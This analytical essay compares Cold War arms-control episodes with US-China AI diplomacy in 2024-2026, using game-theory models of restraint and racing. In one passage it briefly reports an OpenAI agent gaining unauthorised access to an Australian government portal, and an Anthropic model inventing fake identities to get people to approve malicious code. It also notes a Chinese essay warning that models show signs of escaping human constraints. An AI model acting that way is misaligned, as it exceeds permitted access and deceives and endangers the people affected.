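Cold War leaders, unlike players in a war game, faced the real consequences of their decisions. Many of their private papers are now open, so historians can often see when a leader took up an idea and what reasons he gave his advisers. The papers can't show what he would have done if nobody had proposed the idea in public, but for four episodes between 1957 and 1972, they make some explanations much more likely than others.

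### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that they were losing a missile race. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, then running for president, said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

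American intelligence agencies had made similar forecasts. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records how their estimates changed:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |

Even the last estimate was slightly too high. The analysts could monitor Soviet test flights but had little evidence about how many missiles the Soviets were deploying, so they assumed a large and steady build-up. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

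Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He could make such boasts whether or not they were true, but they seem to have helped convince his rival.

President Eisenhower's administration had reasons to doubt the missile gap, including photographs from U-2 spy planes. According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, the administration couldn't cite the photographs without revealing what the planes could do. A few officials' private doubts therefore did little to change what the public believed. But the photographs covered only part of the Soviet Union, and according to the CIA's history, the agencies did not discover their error until 1961.

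Kennedy took office that January and soon sped up construction of Polaris missile submarines and doubled production capacity for Minuteman, a new American ICBM. His officials could not yet rule out a large Soviet force, so the mistaken race narrative may well have influenced this costly buildup. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap, which suggests the administration had other reasons too.

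McNamara still wanted a large missile buildup after the count was corrected, which also points to other reasons. On September 23, 1961, two days after the new estimate, he recommended expanding the American force of ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 to 1,887 by 1967 (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). He put the Soviet force at only 25 to 50 ICBM launchers but expected it to have several hundred ICBMs by 1964. He wanted enough American missiles to survive a surprise attack and then destroy Soviet bases. The Air Force and Navy had asked for 3,569.

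The United States built most of what he recommended. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers. He also conceded that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known the Soviets' plans.

The race narrative therefore explains the hurry of early 1961 better than the final size of the force. The armed services wanted the missiles anyway, and the Air Force, which would operate the ICBMs, consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. In September 1961 it still expected about 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, at least twice as many as the other agencies did, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

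### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

The best historical case for Sourbut's conjecture came later, under Kennedy. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people around the world feared the radioactive fallout. In his June speech, *American University Commencement* (1963), Kennedy asked Americans not to see conflict with the Soviet Union as inevitable and to "direct attention to our common interests". He announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

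The Soviet government broadcast the speech and let newspapers print it. On July 2 Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, eight weeks after the speech. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Kennedy's halt in testing quickly led to the treaty.

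The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a fuller version of this argument in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He thought that each side's suspicion made it read the other's actions as hostile, which reinforced the suspicion. A leader could interrupt this cycle by making small public gestures without a prior agreement, much as the psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended in 1962. If the other side responded in kind, both could move on to harder negotiations. Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's speech within five days and announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Later in June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline.

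Etzioni argued that these gestures worked by changing how each side saw the other. He did not think they gave up much military power. By autumn the process had slowed, which Etzioni blamed on the approaching American election, objections from allies such as West Germany, and worry in Washington that public hopes were rising too fast.

One problem for his account is that Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the talks before the speech. On April 11 Kennedy privately offered to send an envoy to Moscow for a visit that would attract "as little attention as possible" (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*). Four days later he and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered in a letter to send senior representatives to discuss a test ban (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace campaigner, had also been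 carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and contributed language to the speech.

The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account from 1963, attributes the decision to negotiate to these private exchanges. This fits the hypothesis that salience reflects decisions already made. But the memorandum adds that few people in the American government knew about the decision until Kennedy announced it. Officials therefore learned from the speech what the president wanted, and that their colleagues knew it too. Three days later, a group of them met to discuss what the American negotiator might propose in Moscow.

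Kennedy's promise not to test also meant giving up very little for the first year. According to the memorandum, he made it partly because the Soviets seemed about to start new tests in the atmosphere, while the United States would not be ready until the summer of 1964. A suspicious Soviet analyst who knew this would have had little reason to treat the promise as proof of good intentions.

The United States had already raised the idea of a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). On September 3, 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan publicly proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, without requiring inspectors, and Khrushchev formally rejected it six days later. The public offer was much the same as in 1963, but in 1961 the Soviet Union had just begun a series of tests that would soon include the largest nuclear explosion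 in history. By 1963 both countries had finished large test programmes and had less to lose by stopping.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may also have made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to agree. A State Department *Editorial Note* quotes Kennedy's message to Khrushchev, sent as the crisis ended, saying that they should give priority to a test ban. The crisis had shown both men how easily they could end up in a nuclear war. In the RAND model of AI, the equivalent would be a rise in the perceived danger of racing. But fear alone was not enough to produce a treaty, since talks in January 1963 still failed.

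Those talks failed over how to detect cheating. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By April it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering three. Khrushchev suspected the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

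An explosion in the atmosphere is much easier to detect from abroad than one underground. When the Soviets resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost immediately. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. This helps explain why a limited ban was possible, but Khrushchev had rejected such a ban in 1961 and 1962, when it would not have needed inspectors either.

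Khrushchev may have changed his mind in 1963 because of China. On June 14 the Chinese Communist Party published a long attack on Soviet policy, and talks between the two parties in July went badly. China was developing its own nuclear weapons and would need to test them. W. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate. Khrushchev changed his mind within weeks of both Kennedy's speech and the party's published attack, so the timing doesn't show which influenced him more.

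Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev did tell Harriman the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He had little reason to flatter Kennedy by then, since they had already settled the treaty. The speech probably made him more confident that Kennedy would see an agreement through. It may also have helped win over the US Senate, which approved the treaty 80 to 19.

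The treaty required only a modest sacrifice. It protected people from fallout, but both countries kept developing weapons through underground tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, supported the treaty only after the White House promised to continue underground testing and improve its detection of Soviet tests.

### The slow acceptance of limits on missile defence

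The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles because such defences could lead to an arms race. Suppose a country thinks it needs 100 missiles to deter its rival, and the rival builds defences that can shoot down half of them. The country can build another 100 to keep its deterrent, but then both countries have spent a great deal of money and neither is safer. During a crisis, a country with good defences might also be more tempted to attack first, because it could hope to stop the missiles its rival had left.

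Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces this way of thinking to a group of American scientists and strategists that included Schelling. Many of them worked at RAND, Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and some went on to advise the Kennedy administration. Members of the group also took their ideas to Soviet scientists, often at the Pugwash conferences, international meetings on nuclear weapons and other dangers, held since 1957.

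At a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued for limits on missile defence. Most of the Soviet participants were unconvinced. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows the argument through later meetings and into the Soviet government. He argues that Soviet scientists had few ways to reach their leaders, but that those who reached them could have a large influence because so few people made the decisions. The organisers of unofficial US-China meetings on AI similarly hope that participants can influence their governments.

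McNamara came to agree with the American scientists. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* argues that the Soviets would have to respond to an American missile defence by building more offensive weapons. In June 1967, he and President Lyndon Johnson made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin angrily rejected it. He thought it was moral to defend one's country and immoral to build weapons for attacking another.

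The option was already salient to Kosygin at Glassboro, where he was discussing it with the people who had proposed it, but he thought it was a bad one. McNamara's belief did not settle American policy either. In September, according to the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy American system would set off an "action-reaction" cycle. But under pressure from Congress and the military, he announced a lighter system in the same speech and justified it mainly as a defence against China.

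Some Soviet scientists were more receptive. Four weeks after the summit, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defences. The leadership refused to let him make the argument in a newspaper when he asked. The two governments began formal arms talks in November 1969. In May 1972 they agreed to limit each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site.

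The Soviets also had practical reasons to agree. Their system around Moscow was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack. In August 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed work on an American system to continue, so Soviet leaders faced a competitor with better technology. They had also nearly caught up in ICBMs, which let them negotiate as equals. Satellites could photograph the large radars and launch sites that a national defence would need, so each side could check whether the other was building one.

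Interests can therefore explain why the Soviets were ready to bargain. They explain less well why both sides chose to limit defences, since the Soviet Union could have responded to the American system by improving its own. Adler and Evangelista make a good case that years of discussion between specialists made this option respectable. But the treaty came more than eight years after the meeting in India, and a politician's speech probably couldn't have had the same effect.

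### The missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to Soviet territory. On October 25, 1962, the columnist Walter Lippmann suggested that each country remove its missiles, and some historians think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took this as a hint from the White House. Two days later, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters.

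Everyone involved now knew about the option, and Kennedy told his advisers that most people would consider it a fair trade. But if he accepted it openly, he would seem to be giving up an ally's protection because of a Soviet threat. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, as long as Moscow did not present this as part of a deal. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The United States removed the last Jupiters in April 1963.

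The secret promise may not have been necessary. Khrushchev seems to have been ready to withdraw before he read the ambassador's report, because he feared an American invasion of Cuba and a wider war. Even so, Kennedy made a concession in private that he was unwilling to make in public. The Jupiters were obsolete and Polaris submarines could replace them, so removing them was mostly a political sacrifice.

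In the AI game, publicity can make restraint harder. In the original assurance game, a government needs to be at least 2/3 sure that the other will restrain itself. Now suppose that a leader who publicly chooses restraint also loses *k* in support at home, whatever the other side does. Restraint then averages 4*p* − *k* and racing still averages 2 + *p*, so *p*, the leader's confidence in the other side's restraint, must be at least (2 + *k*)/3. If *k* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 67 to 83 percent. If *k* is more than 1, the leader will race even if he is certain that the other side will restrain itself.

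A public offer can therefore raise each side's confidence and still make cooperation less likely, if it also makes cooperating politically harder and this outweighs the added confidence. Research on diplomacy suggests why publicity might make it harder. David Stasavage (2004) argues in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* that negotiators who know the public is watching may show their loyalty by refusing to compromise. Shuhei Kurizaki (2007) argues in *Efficient Secrecy* that a private threat can work better than a public one, because the other side can give way without being humiliated.

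Secret promises can also be more believable than they look. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo points out that a leader who makes a secret concession gives the rival a way to embarrass him. Khrushchev could have revealed Kennedy's promise, which gave Kennedy a reason to keep it.

But publicity doesn't always hurt a leader. Many voters were afraid of fallout, so Kennedy could hope to gain support by offering a test ban, which makes *k* negative. When *k* is -0.5, the required confidence falls to 50 percent. Publicly removing the Jupiters, however, would have looked like retreating under threat and sacrificing Turkey's interests. An AI incident hotline is probably more like the test ban. An American promise to loosen chip controls in return for Chinese restraint would be more like removing the Jupiters, especially if Beijing had publicly demanded it.

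Secrecy works only for some kinds of agreement. A few officials could arrange to remove 15 missiles without explaining why, but companies can't obey a limit on AI training they don't know about. Secrecy can also mislead later leaders. Because Kennedy's officials denied that there had been a deal, Americans believed for years that firmness alone had ended the crisis.

Kennedy used both methods to pursue the test ban. He explored the idea privately in April, when a refusal would have done him little harm, and spoke publicly in June, when he knew Khrushchev would receive his envoy. A president who publicly proposed joint limits on AI without first sounding out Beijing would skip Kennedy's first step.

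### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The test ban, the ABM Treaty and the Turkish concession all left each government with what it most wanted. Both superpowers could still test underground and keep the offensive missiles they relied on for deterrence. They could also check the main terms without sending inspectors to each other's bases. Joint limits on automated AI research would be harder to arrange, both because they would restrict what each country fears losing and because outsiders could not easily observe a violation.

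As Sinha's comparison with the test ban suggests, secret AI training is more like the underground tests that the superpowers left out of the treaty. Chinese officials might also share Khrushchev's worry that inspectors would find out how weak their country was. A limit on very large new data centres would be more like the ABM Treaty, since satellites can see the buildings and some of their power supply.

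Kennedy could also stop American atmospheric tests by giving an order, because the government carried them out. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a president who promised a pause would need their consent or the legal power to compel them. The president might have to win them over, as Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs, with promises about what they could continue to do. But a company can slow down without waiting for a treaty, which no maker of nuclear weapons could do independently of its government.

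Another difference is that AI changes faster than Cold War weapons did. In 1961 McNamara told Kennedy that the United States would learn of an unexpectedly large Soviet build-up in time to respond, even though a new protected Minuteman missile took about 26 months to deliver. The gap between the leading American and Chinese AI models is only a few months. If discussions between specialists again took eight years to change a government's position, the systems the specialists had set out to limit would be long out of date.

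Governments can act much faster when they have already done the preparation. Harriman's team settled the test ban in Moscow in only about ten days, but the United States and Britain had already presented a draft limited treaty in August 1962. The Soviets rejected that draft, and it was still available when Khrushchev changed his mind.

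## Have cooperative proposals changed what Washington and Beijing do about AI?

Between 2024 and 2026, American and Chinese officials adopted a few of the least demanding proposals for cooperation on AI. They had plenty of ready-made proposals to choose from, much as Harriman had a draft treaty that let him settle the test ban quickly. Someone outside government had usually suggested the adopted ideas first, but there is little evidence that these suggestions caused the official steps. Neither government has agreed to give up any AI capability.

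The table grades each step by what it required of the governments. An *institution* here means a standing arrangement that officials must staff and maintain. It takes more effort than talk but less sacrifice than a decision to give up something important.

| Step | Grade | Evidence that outside proposals helped cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Talk | Weak |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Talk | Weak |
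| Agreement in Beijing to discuss AI, May 2026 | Talk | Weak |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Institution | Weak |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Institution, unfinished | Moderate |
| New US limits on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Costly decision, against cooperation | None |
| Reported understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Talk | Very weak |

### Experts began in 2019

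The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University began a Track II dialogue on AI and security in October 2019. They have held twelve rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by a recent graduate in international relations. Two private foundations have paid for the dialogue, so neither government could end it by cutting its funding.

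Four years later, in November 2023, the US and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration. Two weeks after that, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California that their officials would hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024.

Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl published *Laying the Groundwork for US-China AI Dialogue* at Brookings the month before the Geneva talks, but the presidents had already decided to hold them. The earlier Track II meetings are a more plausible influence because they dealt with security, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that the Geneva talks focused on military uses of AI. However, both countries are nuclear powers and would probably have seen military AI as worth discussing without experts' advice.

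The Track II meetings probably did not shape the Geneva talks, since the governments did not agree on what sort of people to send.

The dialogue's most concrete product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Brookings and Tsinghua published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Experts proposed this option, one of the least demanding forms of cooperation, and carried it out themselves, but nobody brought it into government. China Focus notes that there is no mechanism for getting the definitions into the work of the US agency that develops technical standards.

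In March 2024, AI researchers from the US and China met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines, including one on AI-enabled weapons development. That November, Biden and Xi said humans should control nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government already wanted this, so the researchers probably didn't change either government's policy.

The researchers might still have helped each government learn that the other would agree, which is the kind of knowledge Sourbut had in mind. Many Chinese institutions in this field work closely with the state and could have passed on such a message, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

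### Sixteen quiet months

Official cooperation on AI largely stopped when Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China, by contrast, supported multilateral oversight.

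Meanwhile, experts from the two countries talked more. They met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people, and at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI. Official cooperation declined over the same period, so expert discussion was not enough to increase it.

This is a better test of Track II meetings than of Sourbut's conjecture, because the extra discussion may not have made cooperation more salient to the officials who mattered. China Focus explains that the Americans who attend these meetings seldom mix with those who advise Congress on AI strategy.

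China Focus' essay describes no official framework for AI cooperation and suggests there might never be one under Trump. But the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue in May 2026. Someone who had studied the Track II network closely didn't expect this, so something outside that network had probably changed.

The most likely cause is Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. The company announced it on April 7, five weeks before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks.

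Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute agrees that Mythos was at least part of the reason. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, she writes that Beijing first treated the model as American hype, or as an excuse to deny China access. Chinese officials then worried that American companies could develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving its telephone networks and logistics systems exposed.

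Mythos drew attention to a danger rather than to cooperation. In the formal models, it would have increased the harm that each government expected from an unrestrained race. MacCarthy and Schonander had also publicly urged the presidents to restart official talks. But Track II experts had kept making the case for cooperation throughout the quiet months, so their arguments can't explain why the governments acted when they did. They might explain why officials responded to Mythos with a dialogue instead of only strengthening their own cyber defences.

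The agreement was vague. Bessent described a protocol for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. In the week after the summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China had set no date and that the United States had issued no similar statement.

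### A dialogue inside the trade talks

By September the two governments had established the dialogue on a small scale. China's commerce ministry said Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade talks with the United States, would run it as part of those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Negotiators held the first session during trade talks in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23.

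Xi met Trump at the White House on September 24, after the first session of the dialogue had finished. Hours before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. These statements gave an incomplete picture of American policy, because his own negotiators had already begun the dialogue.

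This order of events fits the hypothesis that talk reflects decisions already made. Prominent public discussion of the dialogue mostly came after the first session, when the two governments announced the results of the summit. Amodei's September essay could not have started the dialogue, because the governments had agreed to it in May.

Officials also did not follow published advice about how to run the dialogue. In July MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended keeping chip controls out of the talks and sending technical experts along with senior officials. The governments instead gave the dialogue to their chief trade negotiators, who also handle disputes over chips. Published proposals could still have helped persuade officials to hold the talks, but this choice makes it less likely that they were following a published plan.

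One part of the plan is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander proposed in July. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Bessent had already used the phrase "best practices" in May, so MacCarthy and Schonander may have been developing his idea.

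### The incident channel

The strongest case that outside proposals had influence is the channel for AI incidents that the presidents agreed to in September. After the Beijing summit, the analyst Paul Triolo argued in DigiChina's forum that Mythos warranted "guardrails, crisis channels, and defensive cooperation". The Center for American Progress had also proposed an "AI red phone". Both proposals were specific, and the governments adopted something very similar.

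However, several real incidents had also occurred. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. It also describes an incident, made public in August, in which an Anthropic model invented fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Officials who read about these cases might have thought of a hotline without a think tank's help.

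The agreement's lack of detail is weak evidence that officials started from a familiar idea. As late as November 17, they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash. If officials had started by looking for a remedy to the break-ins, they would probably have defined "incident" first.

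The two governments seem to have agreed to a well-known proposal before deciding what it was for, as one would expect if its salience had influenced them. But summits often produce vague agreements because officials run out of time. The idea may also have come from inside government, since the two countries' militaries agreed at the same summit to finish a memorandum on crisis communication.

Officials were also selective about which public proposals they took up. The Center for American Progress had asked the governments to set up the red phone and to discuss moderating the speed of AI development. Pacing was probably the more prominent idea, because several leaders of American AI companies were calling for tighter regulation or a slower pace that September. Prominence therefore can't explain why the governments agreed to the phone line and not to a limit on speed. The difference in burden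 can explain it, because a phone line doesn't slow anyone's research.

The channel may be hard to use, since neither government can easily check the other's claim that an AI break-in was an accident. After the Beijing summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had each raised the other country's cyberattacks. Trump added, "what they do, we do too". Each government therefore has reason to suspect that a break-in the other calls an accident was intentional.

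### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The September texts match almost word for word on the incident channel. The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen are much further apart:

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep AI models from nonstate actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and an incident channel |
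| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions by AI | Coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |

Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions in a television interview the day after the meeting. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention military decisions. According to the report, Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi had said much the same in September. Bessent may have been describing a more specific conversation, or he may have applied Xi's general principle to weapons himself.

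The two governments have disagreed before about what their presidents agreed, which is some reason for caution. In September the White House announced that Trump and Xi would both use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In May the White House reported that the presidents shared the goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that Chinese statements did not affirm this.

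Even Bessent's account leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation" should start without a human. If a general approved an attack and then let a thousand drones choose their own targets, that would meet the second standard but not the first.

The difference matters because the United States is expanding this kind of force. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent's rule about major operations probably wouldn't hinder the command.

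Others had proposed similar rules before the meeting. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill, which Congress has not passed, to preserve human accountability and judgment in the use of military AI. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was also an obvious starting point. But no public evidence connects the bill or the statement to the conversation in Shenzhen, and it isn't certain that China agreed to the rule.

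The two governments had also promised another session of the AI dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether they held one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promise to refer to the presidents' meeting, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. But neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions a session or anything the dialogue had produced, such as an exchange of testing methods or a definition of an incident.

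Trump's language became more cooperative in the autumn. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he still warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). After the meeting he announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

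Calls for pacing could have influenced this change, but Trump may have wanted to sound more careful because the Republican Party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections and most American voters favour stricter rules for AI. Either way, he didn't name a regulation he would accept.

### The trade truce and the American lead

Trade may also explain the year's agreements. In October 2025 the two governments had agreed to a one-year truce in their trade war, and both wanted to keep it going. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi aimed to extend the truce at the Beijing summit because China's economy was struggling and he wanted to avoid new tariffs and export controls. Talking about AI safety was an easy way for both presidents to show that relations were improving.

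The truce would explain why trade negotiators run the dialogue, and why Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement alongside tariff cuts and the loan of two giant pandas. But the truce had been in place for six months when the AI talks restarted, so it doesn't explain their timing as well as Mythos does. It also doesn't explain why the presidents chose to discuss break-ins by AI agents rather than an easier subject.

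The governments have extended the trade truce to January 10, 2027. If it ends, what they do next may show why they are talking about AI. The AI dialogue will probably fade if it mainly serves the trade talks. But if both governments fear what AI agents might do, they will probably keep the incident channel open even in a new trade war.

Trump's belief that the United States leads in AI may also have made talks easier. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said in an AFP report in The Straits Times that this belief "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions about AI. A president who thought China was about to overtake the United States might see talks as a trap.

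A weakness of this explanation is that Trump cited the same lead as a reason to call off his own AI order in May, a week after he met Xi in Beijing. His confidence in that lead seems to make him willing to discuss safety but unwilling to accept anything that might slow American companies down. Chan himself thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Bessent made a similar distinction after Shenzhen. He said that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI, and that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". If the administration uses that distinction to decide what to discuss with China, it will accept only cooperation that doesn't affect the race, and it would reject a joint speed limit however often people talked about one.

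### Chips and the language of winning

The governments also began to describe their relationship in friendlier terms. In May the White House repeated China's phrase about a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", and both governments used it again in September. This allows a rough test of what friendlier official language does. If it had changed how officials made decisions that require giving something up, chip policy would be a natural place to see it.

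Chip policy changed for reasons other than cooperative proposals. In December 2025, five months before the AI talks resumed, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. By the Beijing summit, China had reportedly received none because its own government was restricting purchases. Lee explains that Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials worried about depending on American technology. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the presidents had not discussed chip controls at the summit.

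On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. Global Times reports that the rules came while Nvidia was facing scrutiny over alleged chip smuggling, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to them. So Washington loosened its controls in the months when officials said little about cooperation, and tightened them when official talk of it was near its height.

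That is the opposite of what we would expect if salience drove chip policy, but it doesn't rule out cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the two separate, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, supports both tighter chip controls and safety talks. An administration that agreed with them would have no reason to change its chip rules because of an AI dialogue.

Access to Mythos is a better test, because it concerns the same danger as the talks. Triolo suggested that Washington consider letting China use such models to protect its critical infrastructure. Washington would have had to give up some security, since the same model could help Chinese hackers. In June the US government instead ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and a safer version of it. It later lifted the restriction on the safer version, but as of July it still limited the latest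 Mythos model to approved American users. Triolo's public proposal apparently had no effect, and he himself called Chinese access "politically radioactive".

More talk of cooperation doesn't mean that officials have given up the idea of a race. At the press conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump also told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins", evidently seeing no contradiction.

### Who can say it

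American politicians face different risks when they propose cooperation. Conservatives attacked Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists, but that same spring the Trump administration was able to agree to discuss AI with the Chinese government.

Cooperative proposals may have made cooperation politically harder for some people than for others. In the version of the AI game with a political penalty, *k*, a left-wing senator probably has a larger *k* than a Republican president whose supporters trust him to be tough on China. Advocates might therefore achieve more by persuading someone like Bessent in private than by getting more of Trump's opponents to speak in public.

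The attacks also give an official who got an idea from Sanders, or from a meeting with Chinese scientists, good reason not to admit it. The public record could therefore understate the influence of outside proposals on the official steps, particularly in Washington.

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

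The essay came too late to have caused the September agreements. It fits Lee's account of growing concern in Beijing since the spring, and it may make it easier for other Chinese officials to express that concern. It also gives Washington some evidence that Beijing sees losing control of AI as a serious danger. In the formal models, restraint makes sense only if both governments hold that view.

However, the essay is weak evidence that the warning is sincere, because a government that only wanted American companies to slow down would also have a reason to publish it. American officials would have more reason to believe the warning if China limited its own companies, for example by making them delay a powerful model that had failed a safety test.

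## Have public calls for coordination changed what AI companies do?

In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down, which companies can do without a treaty. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had let in outside evaluators and Anthropic had delayed a training run, but the companies had not agreed on any limit to the speed of development. Since each company could see the others' statements, this suggests that not knowing whether rivals were willing was not the only obstacle.

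### From June to September

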